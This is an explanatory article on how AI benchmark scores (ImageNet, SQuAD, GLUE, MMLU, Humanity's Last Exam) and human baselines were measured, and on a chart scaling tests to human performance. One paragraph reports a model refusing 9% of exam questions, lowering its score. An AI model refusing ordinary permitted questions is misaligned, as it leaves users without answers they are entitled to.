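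The study also estimates that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given accuracy every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown had earlier found a halving time of 16 months for matching AlexNet, which lies within that range. But Erdil and Besiroglu show that such estimates depend heavily on the target accuracy. In their model, the halving time is 7.7 months for 60% accuracy and about 20 days for 88%. The two differ because old algorithms could reach 60% with a bit more computing power, but almost no amount would get them to 88%.

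The split is best treated as approximate. The year terms include the effect of anything outside the formula that improved over time, such as faster software for graphics chips. The formula also assumes a constant pace of algorithmic progress, because there was too little data to estimate a changing one. Algorithms and computing power are also hard to separate, since some methods help only at scale. When Andrej Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's 1989 digit reader, a miniature version of a modern design called a vision transformer did poorly with 1989 amounts of computing power. But other modern techniques cut the old network's error by more than half with no extra data or computing power, which is fairly direct evidence that better methods matter in their own right.

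### Tests after ImageNet

In newer tests, systems answer questions about a picture instead of naming what is in it. The questions in the Visual Question Answering challenge are open-ended. Stanford HAI reported that the best system of 2022 scored 84.3%, against about 80% for people. The top score passed the human score while ImageNet accuracy was flat.

General-purpose AI models, which take both text and images, are now tested on harder questions. MMMU, released in late 2023, has about 11,500 questions from university exams and textbooks, with images such as circuit diagrams, medical scans and sheet music. The first models tested scored below 60%, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 84% in August 2025. A harder version, MMMU-Pro, leaves out questions that models could answer without the image and offers up to ten possible answers instead of four. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 81% on MMMU-Pro in November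 2025.

These scores cannot extend the ImageNet curve, because they also measure reading, reasoning and specialist knowledge. A model may get a chemistry question wrong because it misreads the diagram or because it lacks the chemistry knowledge, and either mistake lowers the score by the same amount.

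## Reading and language-understanding tests

Researchers have replaced their main tests of written language every few years since 2016. The table covers six of the best known. Each starting score is the best full-test result in the paper that introduced the test. The human baselines range from paid crowd workers' scores to an estimate for specialists.

| Test | Launch | Starting score | Human baseline | Machines passed it |
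|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | June 2016 | 51.0% | 91.2% | autumn 2018 |
| GLUE | April 2018 | 70.0 | 87.1 | June 2019 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | June 2018 | 66.3% | 89.5% | March 2019 |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 71.5 | 89.8 | January 2021 |
| MMLU | September 2020 | 48.9% | 89.8% | December 2023 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | 8.0% | none | |

Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) observed in *Dynabench* that machines used to need decades to match human scores but now routinely did so within a few years. The table fits that, but the wait did not keep shrinking. It was 9 months for SQuAD 2.0, 14 for GLUE, 20 for SuperGLUE and 39 for MMLU. The later tests were harder, and in 2020 researchers also changed how they tested systems.

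### Finding an answer in a paragraph

SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, tests whether a system can find the answer to a question in a paragraph from Wikipedia. Crowd workers wrote 107,785 questions about 536 articles, and every answer is a run of words from the paragraph. In one example from *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), a passage on weather describes water vapour falling "under gravity", and the correct answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity".

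The usual score, F1, gives partial credit. It combines precision $P$, here the share of the system's words that are in the reference answer, with recall $R$, the share of the reference answer's words that the system found:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A system that answers "under gravity" has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, so its F1 score is 67%. Under the stricter exact-match rule, it scores 0%.

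The first system's 51.0% was a low starting point. Rajpurkar and colleagues used logistic regression, a simple statistical method, and limited it to phrases marked out by a grammar program. Almost 23% of the correct answers were not among those phrases. Within four months a neural network had reached 70.3%, and by November 2016 the best published result was 77.8%, according to *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a rival test. Extending that rise of about five points a month would have put machines past 91.2% by February 2017, but they didn't pass it until autumn 2018.

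The date when systems passed human performance on SQuAD depends on the scoring rule. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) gives the human scores as 91.2% for F1 and 82.3% for exact match. Systems from Alibaba and Microsoft passed the exact-match score in January 2018, well before any system passed the F1 score. The date also depends on which human score is used, since published human F1 scores for SQuAD range from 80.7% to 91.2%.

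Every question in SQuAD 1.1 has an answer in its paragraph, so a system can simply pick the most plausible phrase. SQuAD 2.0 added 53,775 questions that their paragraphs do not answer, according to *Question Answering Survey* (2021), and systems have to recognise these and decline to answer. A neural system that scored about 86% on the old version scored 66% on the new one. A curve joining the two versions would show a fall of about 20 points, even though the system had not become worse at reading.

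### GLUE and SuperGLUE

GLUE combines nine existing tasks into one average score. Systems have to judge, for instance, whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a film review is favourable, or whether one sentence follows from another. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *GLUE*, also wrote a separate set of sentence pairs for diagnosing errors. One pair is:

- "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying."
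- "I have never seen a hummingbird."

The second sentence does not follow from the first, since the speaker may have seen plenty of hummingbirds in flight, but the first does follow from the second. To get both right, a system has to handle the double negative instead of just detecting that the sentences share most of their words.

The best of the original systems averaged 70.0 on GLUE, but its scores varied widely between tasks. It got 90.4% on film reviews, while on a task about what a pronoun refers to, no system did better than always giving the most common answer. Wang and colleagues concluded that solving GLUE was "beyond the capabilities of current models and methods".

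Their judgement of existing methods was correct, but it turned out to be a poor guide to the next year's scores because better methods soon arrived. In October 2018, Google published BERT, a neural network that first learned from large amounts of ordinary text by predicting missing words and was then trained further on each task. BERT raised the GLUE score to 80.5, and by June 2019 the best systems had passed the human baseline of 87.1. Kiela and colleagues describe GLUE as saturated within a year. Wang and colleagues had included tasks with little training data to favour systems that could carry general knowledge of language from one task to another. BERT was such a system, so the benchmark arguably worked as intended.

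GLUE and SQuAD also overlap. One of GLUE's nine tasks is a reworked version of SQuAD in which the system decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Some of the progress on GLUE is therefore the same progress shown on the SQuAD curve.

SuperGLUE, a set of harder tasks, was supposed to last longer than GLUE. Contextual AI, a company whose researchers included some of Dynabench's authors, wrote in 2023 that SuperGLUE saturated faster. That depends on what counts as saturation. Google's T5 model scored 88.9 in October 2019, five months after the launch and less than a point below the human baseline. But no system passed the baseline until January 2021, so by that measure SuperGLUE took longer to saturate than GLUE.

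Systems that scored high on these tests did worse on questions that people wrote to fool them. Kiela and colleagues report that systems with more than 90% accuracy on two standard tests of whether one sentence follows from another could not exceed 50% on the later rounds of one set of these questions. Guessing among the three labels would get about 33%. On SQuAD 1.1, where machines had beaten the human score, adding one relevant sentence to the paragraph could lead a system to the wrong answer.

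### From trained systems to general models

Until 2020, a team that entered SQuAD or GLUE normally trained its system on the benchmark's own training set, which for one GLUE task contained 393,000 labelled sentence pairs. OpenAI's GPT-3, published in May 2020, popularised a different procedure. GPT-3 is a general language model, trained to continue text of all kinds. To test it on SuperGLUE, OpenAI gave it 32 worked examples of a task followed by a new item, and it continued the text with an answer, without any change to its weights. Researchers call this few-shot testing, or zero-shot testing if they give no examples.

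GPT-3 scored 71.8 on SuperGLUE with few-shot prompting, while the best system trained on the tasks scored 89.0. A state-of-the-art curve would therefore exclude GPT-3, one of the most important advances of 2020. A curve that switched to few-shot results would drop by 17 points, even though no system had become worse at language.

A trained system's score reflects how well it can learn a task from thousands of examples, including any quirks in the test writers' phrasing. A few-shot score reflects what a general model can already do when given only a few examples. Few-shot testing is closer to how people use language models, but its scores can be inflated if the test questions appeared in the model's training text.

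Early few-shot scores were also a poor guide to later progress. Kiela and colleagues noted that GPT-3 did barely better than chance on sentence pairs written to fool earlier systems, and took this as evidence that models were still far from human performance on them. By 2023, Contextual AI found that benchmarks were again saturating quickly, with scores rising only slightly less steeply than before the change.

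MMLU suited the new procedure because it has no large training set of its own. Its four-option questions cover 57 subjects, from school mathematics to professional law. GPT-3 scored 43.9% when given five examples per subject, against 25% for guessing. A smaller model trained on other question-answering data scored 48.9%. The starting score therefore depends on whether one includes models with such training.

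Procedure also affects the upper end of the MMLU curve. In December 2023, Google reported that its Gemini Ultra model had scored 90.0%, just above the 89.8% estimated for human experts. The model worked through each question 32 times, and Google took the most common answer when enough of the attempts agreed. With the usual five examples and a single answer, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, below both the human estimate and the 86.4% that OpenAI had reported for GPT-4 nine months earlier.

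Models have since scored above 90% on MMLU without repeated attempts, which leaves little room for improvement. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the record scores that levelled off at 94%. The curve is based on only seven scores and fits them barely better than a straight line, so the ceiling could easily be a few points higher or lower.

### Humanity's Last Exam

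Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) designed *Humanity's Last Exam* so that models would take longer to reach near-perfect scores than they had on earlier tests. Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed to its 2,500 questions, on subjects from quantum mechanics to classical ballet. Each question has a short answer that a grader can check but that should be hard to find by searching the web. One question is about a small bone in a hummingbird's tail: "How many paired tendons are supported by this sesamoid bone?"

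The scores began near zero because of how the organisers chose the questions. Before a contributor could submit a question, several leading models tried to answer it, and the organisers rejected it if the models succeeded. More than 70,000 such attempts produced about 13,000 questions that went on to human reviewers. OpenAI's o1 was one of these models and later got the top full-test score, 8.0%. It still got some questions right because a model can fail a question once and answer it correctly the next time.

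The organisers removed questions that o1 could answer, which makes the first comparisons between models hard to interpret. On the questions without images, o1 scored 7.8%, while OpenAI's o3-mini, which was not used in the filtering, scored 13.4%. The filtering may account for some of that gap. Phan and colleagues also warn against reading much into small changes in scores near zero.

Later scores are too high for this to explain. The table lists some intermediate scores. "Tools" means web search and the ability to run code.

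| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (January 2025) | 8.0% | |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | about 25% | |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | 56.8% | 64.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | | 74.2% |

The Grok 4 figure comes from *ReThinker* (2026), and the Claude Mythos Preview figures come from the web summary *Humanity's Last Exam*. The latest figure is from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

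The first and last rows are not directly comparable because the 74.2% score involved tools, while the 2025 paper describes none in its test procedure. Its models received the question and an instruction to give an explanation, an answer and a confidence level. Tools added 7.9 percentage points to Claude Mythos Preview's score. If they helped Claude Fable 5.2 by the same amount, it would score about 66% without them, and the rise since January 2025 would be 58 points instead of 66. The actual gain from tools could be larger or smaller, but most of the improvement would very likely remain without them.

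Tools also change what the test measures, since a model that can search the web needs to remember less. It may find the test's questions and answers published online. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview with tools, it blocked websites known to discuss the exam. Another Claude model then read the transcripts, and Anthropic marked an answer wrong if it confirmed that Mythos Preview had taken it from such a source.

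Safety rules can affect the score too. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes a test by the firm Artificial Analysis in which an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, scored 53% despite refusing 9% of the questions. If every refusal counted as a wrong answer, the model was right on about 58% of the questions it attempted. A later model could therefore gain several points just by refusing less often.

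Scores may also have less room to rise than the 26 points between 74.2% and a perfect score. In an audit of 200 questions, Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed with the official answer 15.4% of the time. Not all of the disputed official answers are wrong, but the highest achievable score is probably well below 100%.

### From reading to expert knowledge

The hummingbird question from GLUE's diagnostic set requires ordinary English and some logic, while the one from Humanity's Last Exam requires specialist knowledge of anatomy. The task itself changed in the language tests, whereas the speech tests still involved turning sound into words, even as the recordings became harder.

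SQuAD questions required little outside knowledge because the answers were in the accompanying passage. Rajpurkar and colleagues sorted 192 of the questions by the kind of reasoning involved. Most required matching the question to text with different wording or sentence structure. Only 9.1% required world knowledge to make that match, and 13.6% required combining several sentences. MMLU supplied no passage, so a model had to know the subject. Humanity's Last Exam emphasises difficult mathematics and graduate-level expertise, and about 14% of its questions include an image that the model has to interpret. A single "language" trend line through all these tests would therefore combine tasks as different as finding a phrase in a paragraph and solving research-level problems.

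Such a line could still be useful if the different abilities rose together. Krakauer tested this on the scores of 39 language models released between 2019 and 2025, using a method psychologists apply to intelligence tests, which measures how much of the variation between models a single common factor can explain. On four tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming, the factor explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024. It explained 64% among models from September 2024 onwards, when companies began training models to reason at length before answering.

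The two groups contained only eight and four models, so the drop could be due to chance. The first figure may also be high partly because newer models were better at everything, which makes any two abilities look closely linked. If the drop is real, a model's score on one language test now predicts its score on another less well than it did in 2023.

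## The chart that scales every test to human performance

A word error rate of 5.8%, a top-5 error of 3.6% and a GLUE score of 80.5 are on different scales, so they can't be plotted directly on one axis. Most people encounter this subject through a chart that rescales each test so that the starting score is −100 and the human baseline is 0. On this chart, the lines climb to human level one after another, and the lines for newer tests are much steeper than those for older ones.

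Kiela and colleagues drew the first version of the chart for their 2021 paper on Dynabench, a website where people write test questions meant to fool AI models. It covered six benchmarks. By 2023, Kiela and three co-authors considered it "hopelessly outdated" and added six more benchmarks on Contextual AI's blog. Our World in Data's version, *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* (2024), shows all twelve and labels each with an ability instead of the test's name.

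| Test | Task | Label on the chart |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | identify handwritten digits | handwriting recognition |
| Switchboard | transcribe telephone calls | speech recognition |
| ImageNet | sort photographs into categories | image recognition |
| SQuAD 1.1 | find answers in a paragraph | reading comprehension |
| SQuAD 2.0 | the same, but some questions have no answer | reading comprehension with unanswerable questions |
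| GLUE | nine language tasks | language understanding |
| SuperGLUE (added 2023) | harder language tasks | nuanced language interpretation |
| MMLU (added 2023) | exam questions in 57 subjects | general knowledge tests |
| HellaSwag (added 2023) | choose how a described scene continues | predictive reasoning |
| BIG-Bench Hard (added 2023) | tasks on which earlier models did worse than people | complex reasoning |
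| GSM8K (added 2023) | solve school maths problems | math problem-solving |
| HumanEval (added 2023) | write short programs | code generation |

The chart's data run from 1998 to 2023. As of early December 2026, Our World in Data had last updated the chart on 2 April 2024 and expected to update it next on 3 January 2027. The underlying data file, *Test scores of the AI relative to human performance* (2024), has values for only four years before 2009. These must come from MNIST or Switchboard because the other tests did not exist yet.

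### From a raw score to the common scale

Contextual AI gives the formula. If $X$ is a system's score, $H$ the human baseline and $S$ the starting score, then

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{X - H}{|S - H|}$$

The starting score is the best machine result in the paper that introduced the test. The formula sets this score to −1, and Our World in Data multiplies all scaled scores by 100. The formula works only when higher scores are better. Raw error rates would put the first system at +1 instead of −1, so error rates on tests like Switchboard must first be converted to accuracy.

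The winning top-5 results from the ImageNet contest make a convenient example. The 2010 winner had an accuracy of 71.8% and the human baseline was 94.9%, a gap of 23.1 percentage points. The 2012 winner scored 83.6%, so

$$\frac{83.6 - 94.9}{|71.8 - 94.9|} = \frac{-11.3}{23.1} \approx -0.49$$

or −49 on the hundred-point scale. In two years machines had closed about half of the original gap.

Now suppose that the contest had begun in 2012. The 83.6% becomes the starting score, and the original gap shrinks to 11.3 points.

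| Year | Top-5 accuracy | Scaled from 2010 | Scaled from 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 71.8% | −100 | |
| 2011 | 74.2% | −90 | |
| 2012 | 83.6% | −49 | −100 |
| 2013 | 88.3% | −29 | −58 |
| 2014 | 93.3% | −7 | −14 |
| 2015 | 96.4% | +6 | +13 |

Every value from 2012 onwards roughly doubles, because the formula now divides by 11.3 instead of 23.1. The 2014 result moves from −7 to −14, which makes that system look further from human level. Progress also looks faster, because the line now takes three years to reach the human baseline instead of five. The starting score affects only the slope and length of the line. The systems still pass the human score in the same year, because that date depends on the human baseline.

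Meta AI estimated that ImageNet took about six years to reach human performance, probably counting from the publication of the image collection in 2009 rather than from the first contest. Figures of three, five and six years can therefore all describe the same event, depending on the starting date.

### What the scale leaves out

Every line starts at −100, no matter how far behind people the machines were at first. For six of the tests, the table shows the original gap and where a perfect score would appear on the scale. Both are calculated from the starting scores and human baselines given earlier.

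| Test | Original gap, in points | Effect of one extra point | Perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | 17.1 | 5.8 | +75 |
| SuperGLUE | 18.3 | 5.5 | +56 |
| ImageNet (top-5) | 23.1 | 4.3 | +22 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 23.2 | 4.3 | +45 |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 40.2 | 2.5 | +22 |
| MMLU | 40.9 | 2.4 | +25 |

A one-point gain on GLUE raises its line more than twice as far as a one-point gain on MMLU. GLUE's line is steep partly because the first systems tested were already close to human performance.

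MNIST is the extreme case, and its long, slow line makes the others look so steep. The best systems of 1998 got fewer than 100 of the 10,000 test digits wrong. If the best of them sets the starting score, as the formula's rule implies, the whole climb from −100 to 0 covers less than one percentage point of accuracy. Had the line started from the weakest method in the same paper, which got 12% of the digits wrong, the best method would already have scored above −10 in 1998. Meta AI counted about 18 years for machines to match people on MNIST. Researchers spent those years on the last few dozen digits, and progress at that stage is slow on any test.

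The formula also doesn't account for the score a system would get by guessing at random, which is about −409 on ImageNet and −158 on MMLU. A value of −100 can therefore represent very different amounts of progress beyond guessing. The first ImageNet winner had already covered about three quarters of the distance from guessing to the human baseline, while the starting system on MMLU had covered just over a third.

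How far a line can rise above zero depends on the human baseline and the original gap. MMLU's line can never rise above +25, and if the highest achievable score is near the 94% that Krakauer estimated, it will stop at about +10. When a line flattens just above zero, it is often because the test has no questions left that a better system could get right. Someone who sees several such lines could conclude instead that AI tends to level off slightly above human ability.

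### Are newer tests falling faster?

The chart's lines get steeper from left to right. By Meta AI's count, models took about 18 years to reach human performance on MNIST, six on ImageNet and one on GLUE. Potts (2021), who co-wrote the Dynabench paper, put the chart on a slide headed "Benchmarks saturate faster than ever" in *Towards more meaningful benchmarks for natural language understanding*.

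Max Roser, who wrote the accompanying article for Our World in Data, agreed that development had sped up but warned in an endnote against overstating it. He pointed out that the apparent speed-up depends partly on when researchers began comparing machines with people.

GLUE shows how large the effect can be. Machines passed its human baseline in June 2019, 14 months after its launch, but its line on the chart leaves out the two decades of language research before the launch. If researchers had written the same questions in April 1998, machines would presumably still have passed the baseline in about 2019, but after 21 years, and progress on GLUE would look slower than progress on MNIST.

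The choice of tests probably exaggerates the speed-up further. Machines had beaten all six tests in the first chart by the time it appeared in 2021. A test from 1998 could be on a list of beaten tests even if machines had taken 23 years to beat it, but a test from 2018 could be there only if they had beaten it within three. Such a list will therefore tend to show shorter times for newer tests even if progress has not accelerated. The 2023 version has less of this bias because it includes BIG-Bench Hard, which Contextual AI said was the one test where models still lagged.

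Both objections concern the length of the lines and don't change the dates when they cross the human baseline. Machines passed that baseline on ImageNet in 2015, on MNIST in about 2016, on Switchboard in 2016 or later (depending on which human score one accepts), on SQuAD 1.1 in 2018, and on SQuAD 2.0 and GLUE in 2019. No machine had matched people on any of the six tests before 2015, and by the middle of 2019 machines had beaten nearly all of the human scores in use. This is good evidence that progress was unusually fast in the 2010s, but weaker evidence that it kept accelerating, since machines took longer to pass the human baseline on SuperGLUE and MMLU than on GLUE.

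Another partial check is to time only the last stretch of each line. The best ImageNet system was 11.3 points below the human baseline in 2012, and the 2015 winner was above it. On SQuAD 1.1, the best published result was 13.4 points below in November 2016, and machines needed about two more years to close the gap. They closed GLUE's 17.1-point gap in 14 months and SuperGLUE's 18.3-point gap in 20. By this measure, the time needed fell from about three years to between one and two. Some of the speed-up therefore seems real, but it is far smaller than a fall from 18 years to one. This comparison makes the big assumption that a point on one test is worth roughly as much as a point on another.

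### The makers' argument against fixed tests

Kiela and colleagues used the chart to criticise the tests. They credited benchmarks with helping to show that their field had made great strides. But people who worked with language models knew that systems which beat the human score could still fail on simple examples and were far from understanding language as people do. When machines beat a test within a year but still lack the ability it is meant to measure, the test is probably at fault, and a steep line on the chart mostly shows how quickly the test stops being useful.

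Meta AI's announcement of Dynabench gave reasons why fixed tests stop being useful. They contain accidental patterns that learning systems are very good at finding. In tests where systems answer questions about pictures, the right answer to "how many" is frequently "2", so a system can do fairly well on those questions without looking at the picture. Designers also have to guess the right difficulty. A test that is too easy soon becomes outdated, and researchers learn little from one that is too hard because every system fails. Designers who aim between the two are partly choosing the score at which a test starts on the chart.

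Replacing saturated tests costs money. Kiela and colleagues report that each validated example in a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another cost about $0.50, while examples written to fool a model cost closer to $1.00. They hoped that the more expensive tests would last long enough to cost less overall. A year later, Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues (2022), in *Dynatask*, cited the trend towards faster saturation as evidence that researchers urgently needed tests they could revise as models improved.

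The chart's makers were promoting their own platform, and showing that systems quickly beat tests helped their case, so their choice of tests deserves scrutiny. They also had other evidence for their main claim, because systems with high scores had done badly on questions written to fool them, but Meta AI had collected some of those questions itself.

Potts used the chart to make both points in one talk. It appeared in a part called "A golden age for NLU" (natural language understanding), which opened with the victory of IBM's Watson computer on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The next part covered failures, including Watson's reply to the clue "Grasshoppers eat it", which was "What is kosher?" *Jeopardy!* contestants must phrase their replies as questions.

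### The chart as evidence of accelerating AI

Most people who reuse the chart want to show how fast AI is improving. Contextual AI noted in 2023 that scientists and publications, including the journal *Science*, had used it as a quick way to show that progress was accelerating. By then the chart's makers partly shared this reading. They described the previous few years as "relentless progress" and pointed out that tests were being solved much sooner after their introduction than before.

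Roser's article used an earlier version of the chart, covering five abilities, to show that machines had gone from below human level to above it on all five tests. It also warned that performance outside the tests was mixed, and that in some real uses AI systems still did much worse than people. The World Economic Forum's *How has AI developed over the years and what's next?* republished the article with that warning but without the endnotes, which contained the caveat about starting dates. In a later article, the World Economic Forum (2024) captioned the chart with a claim of "a rapid acceleration" in AI capabilities over the past decade.

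Other outlets went further. ZME Science ran the headline *AI can now outperform humans in 5 key cognitive ways*, which presented five test results as five human abilities. New Atlas discussed a similar chart from Stanford's 2024 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, and pointed readers to the "close-to-vertical line" of the newest tests. But if machines beat a test within a year or two of its launch, its line will look almost vertical on any axis that covers a decade or more. The slope doesn't show how long researchers had worked on the problem before the launch.

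The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), written for governments, uses the chart more carefully. Its version runs to 2024 and adds tests of mathematics and advanced science. The caption describes significant advances across different domains over two decades, but does not claim that progress is speeding up. The dates when AI systems crossed the human level support the caption's claim much better than they support acceleration.

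The chart's labels cause a separate problem. Mitchell (2024) argued in *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, a reply to a *Nature* headline about the AI Index chart, that beating people on a test named after an ability is not the same as beating them at the ability. The system's training data may have included the test questions or very similar ones. The system may also rely on a shortcut, as did one that seemed to recognise skin cancer but was partly relying on whether the photograph contained a ruler. Even a high score achieved without such problems may not predict real-world performance as it would for a person.

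This criticism applies fairly strongly to Our World in Data's chart, which labels its lines with abilities instead of test names. The "handwriting recognition" test covers only the ten digits, not letters or words. The "speech recognition" test covers telephone conversations in English, and the chart doesn't show that systems made several times as many errors on recordings of dinner parties. The labels make the chart readable to people who have never heard of MNIST or Switchboard, but they describe much broader abilities than the tests measured.

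Will Henshall drew TIME's version of the chart, which appeared in *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down* (2023). He argued that progress is predictable because it comes from three inputs: computing power, data and algorithms. Training a 1957 neural network took about 700,000 operations, while training GPT-4 took an estimated 21 septillion (21 followed by 24 zeros). Experts he interviewed expected the inputs to keep growing for at least a few more years. His forecast that progress was unlikely to slow has held up well so far, judging by the rise in scores on Humanity's Last Exam since 2025.

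The evidence for it came from the inputs, though, and extending the test lines would not have produced it. Most of those lines were already near or above zero in 2023, with little room left to rise. Someone who extended them would have predicted either impossible scores above 100% or a slowdown caused by the tests themselves.

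## How human scores on these tests were measured

"Human level" refers to different people on each test in the combined chart. It means professional transcribers on Switchboard, one practised labeller on ImageNet, and hourly-paid crowd workers on SQuAD and GLUE. Many of these people took only a small part of the test. Their scores could easily have been several points higher or lower, which would have changed the date when machines passed them.

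### Transcribing telephone calls

For years, researchers cited 4% as the human word error rate on conversations like Switchboard's. Lippmann gave this figure in his 1997 comparison of people and machines, citing a "personal communication". Stolcke and Droppo (2017), in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, note that no data accompany it. The closest measurement they cite is from the Linguistic Data Consortium, which publishes the recordings. The Consortium found that very careful transcribers disagreed with each other on 4.1% to 4.5% of words in NIST's 2003 test, and quick ones on 9.6%.

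To measure human error on the 2000 test itself, Xiong and colleagues at Microsoft used a company that already transcribed dozens of hours of speech for Microsoft every week. One week, they added the test recordings to the batch without comment. One person typed each transcript from scratch, and a second listened again and corrected it. The transcribers got 5.9% of words wrong on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome, compared with 5.8% and 11.0% for Microsoft's recogniser.

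The system's lead over human transcribers on Switchboard is about 21 words out of 21,400, and Stolcke and Droppo, who both worked on the system, found that the difference was not statistically significant. The transcribers heard short clips of one speaker at a time, which made the voices clearer but the conversation harder to follow. The team also adjusted the human transcripts by trial and error to suit the scoring rules, which Stolcke and Droppo call "cheating" in the transcribers' favour.

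Saon and colleagues at IBM thought a human error rate of 5.9% looked high next to the older figure of 4% and ran their own measurement. They had a transcription company pick three people with good records and teach them the conventions of the reference transcripts. The transcribers' first pass took 12 to 14 times the length of the recordings, and a fourth, senior transcriber then checked their work.

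| | Switchboard, before check | Switchboard, after check | CallHome, before check | CallHome, after check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcriber 1 | 6.1% | 5.6% | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| Transcriber 2 | 5.3% | 5.1% | 6.9% | 6.8% |
| Transcriber 3 | 5.7% | 5.2% | 8.0% | 7.6% |

IBM's human error rates, 5.1% and 6.8%, are those of Transcriber 2, the best of three transcribers. The three averaged 5.3% and 7.4%, so choosing the best one after seeing the results makes people look slightly more accurate.

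Microsoft's and IBM's human scores differ far more on CallHome, mainly because Microsoft's transcribers left out more words. They dropped "I" 73 times and "and" 59 times, while IBM's best transcriber dropped them 20 and 18 times. IBM's transcribers could hear the whole conversation, which Stolcke and Droppo think may explain much of the gap.

The date of parity on Switchboard depends on which of these figures one uses.

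| Human error rate | How it was obtained | Machines reached it |
|---|---|---|
| 9.6% | quick transcription of the 2003 test | by 2015 |
| 5.9% | Microsoft's routine transcription | 2016 |
| 5.1% | IBM's best transcriber, with checks | 2017 |
| 4% | personal communication | not by 2021 |

On CallHome, Microsoft's system beat the human error rate of 11.3% in 2016, but IBM's system still made 50% more errors than IBM's best transcriber the following year. Saon and colleagues called parity on CallHome "a distant dream".

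Stolcke and Droppo accept that IBM tried more thoroughly to find the limits of human accuracy. But they point out that using even more transcribers, or letting them confer, would lower the error rate further, and ask how much human effort the comparison should allow. That depends on its purpose. A company deciding whether to replace its transcribers should use something like the 5.9%, because that reflects the quality it currently buys. Someone who wants to know how much better a recogniser could get needs the lowest human error rate available.

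Their study also bears on IBM's worry that overlap between the training and test data inflates machine scores on Switchboard, where 36 of the 40 test speakers appear in the training data. Microsoft's recogniser made more errors on the four unfamiliar speakers than on the others, 7.5% against 5.9%. The human transcribers, who had not trained on any of the speakers, showed almost the same gap, 7.7% against 6.0%, so those four people were probably harder to understand. Four speakers is a tiny sample, but the result suggests that the overlap did not inflate the machine's score much.

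### Labelling photographs

The 5.1% human error rate on ImageNet comes from one person. Russakovsky and colleagues built a web page that showed a photograph beside a list of all 1,000 categories, each with 13 example pictures. The labeller practised on 500 images and then chose up to five categories for each of 1,500 test images, which took about a minute per image, or roughly 25 hours in total. A second labeller practised on only 100 images, labelled 258, and had an error rate of 12.0%. Almost half of these errors occurred because the labeller had not considered the right category.

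The first labeller made 76 errors. With a sample of that size, chance alone could move the labeller's error rate up or down by about 1.1 percentage points. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported the first machine result to beat that rate, 4.94%, in February 2015, but the difference was less than 0.2 points, which is effectively a tie. The winning error rate of 3.6% later that year was clearly better than the labeller's.

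People without such practice do much worse. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five people tried the task on a similar web page, taking as long as they liked. Their accuracy ranged from 74% to 89%, with a median of 81%, or an error rate of 19%. The five were the researchers and a few friends, not a random sample, so the median is only a rough guide to what an untrained person would score.

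The table shows when a contest winner first beat each of these human scores.

| Human score | Top-5 error | First winner below it |
|---|---|---|
| Worst of the five informal participants | 26% | 2011 |
| Median informal participant | 19% | 2012 |
| Second trained labeller | 12.0% | 2013 |
| Best informal participant | 11% | 2014 |
| First trained labeller | 5.1% | 2015 |
| Either trained labeller correct | 2.4% | 2017 |

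Machines therefore passed people in 2012 when measured against the informal median, and in 2015 when measured against the usual figure. On the combined chart's scale, a human baseline of 81% accuracy would move the 2012 winner's score from −49 to +28.

The 2.4% error rate in the last row is too demanding a standard for machines. Russakovsky and colleagues took the 204 images that both people had labelled and counted an image as correct if either person got it right. The two people therefore had up to ten guesses per image between them, while machines get five. The 2.4% also represents only five missed images, two of which the researchers thought had wrong reference labels.

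Later accounts tend to leave out that only two people were tested. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), for instance, gives about 5% as the error rate of "a trained human", but only one of the two had that error rate.

*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* describes a more careful comparison, with five trained labellers and a scoring rule that accepts more than one correct label per image. By that standard, models did not match the best labeller until 2020, five years later than the date usually given for parity with a skilled person. The table omits this result because the scoring differs too much.

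### Digits, paragraphs and sentence pairs

The human error rate on MNIST is usually given as 0.2%, or 20 digits out of 10,000. Keysers (2007), in *Comparison and Combination of State-of-the-art Techniques for Handwritten Character Recognition*, traces it to researchers at AT&T and notes that nobody had measured it on the whole test set. The best system of 2013 got 21 digits wrong, one more than the human figure.

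*An Improved Nearest Neighbour Classifier* (2022) cites a much higher human error rate, more than 1.5%, for the older NIST digits from which MNIST was made. Its authors also tried a related set of digits themselves and still got more than 1.5% wrong after a few days of practice. These digits may be harder than MNIST's. But if people do as badly on MNIST, machines were already ahead when it came out in 1998, and the chart would no longer show a long climb to human-level handwriting recognition.

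For SQuAD, the human score measures agreement between crowd workers. At least three people answered each test question, at a recommended pace of 24 seconds per question. Rajpurkar and colleagues treated the second answer as the human attempt and scored it against the others. It scored 86.8% on F1, which gives partial credit, and 77.0% on exact match.

Most mismatches were about where a phrase should begin or end. One person might answer "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough". If the longer answer is the reference, the shorter one contains two of its four words, because the scorer ignores "the". The shorter answer then gets an F1 score of 67% and no credit for an exact match, although both people understood the passage. Machines could learn from the training set how long answers usually are. They could also match any of the reference answers, while the human answer was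 itself taken from the references and could match only the remaining ones.

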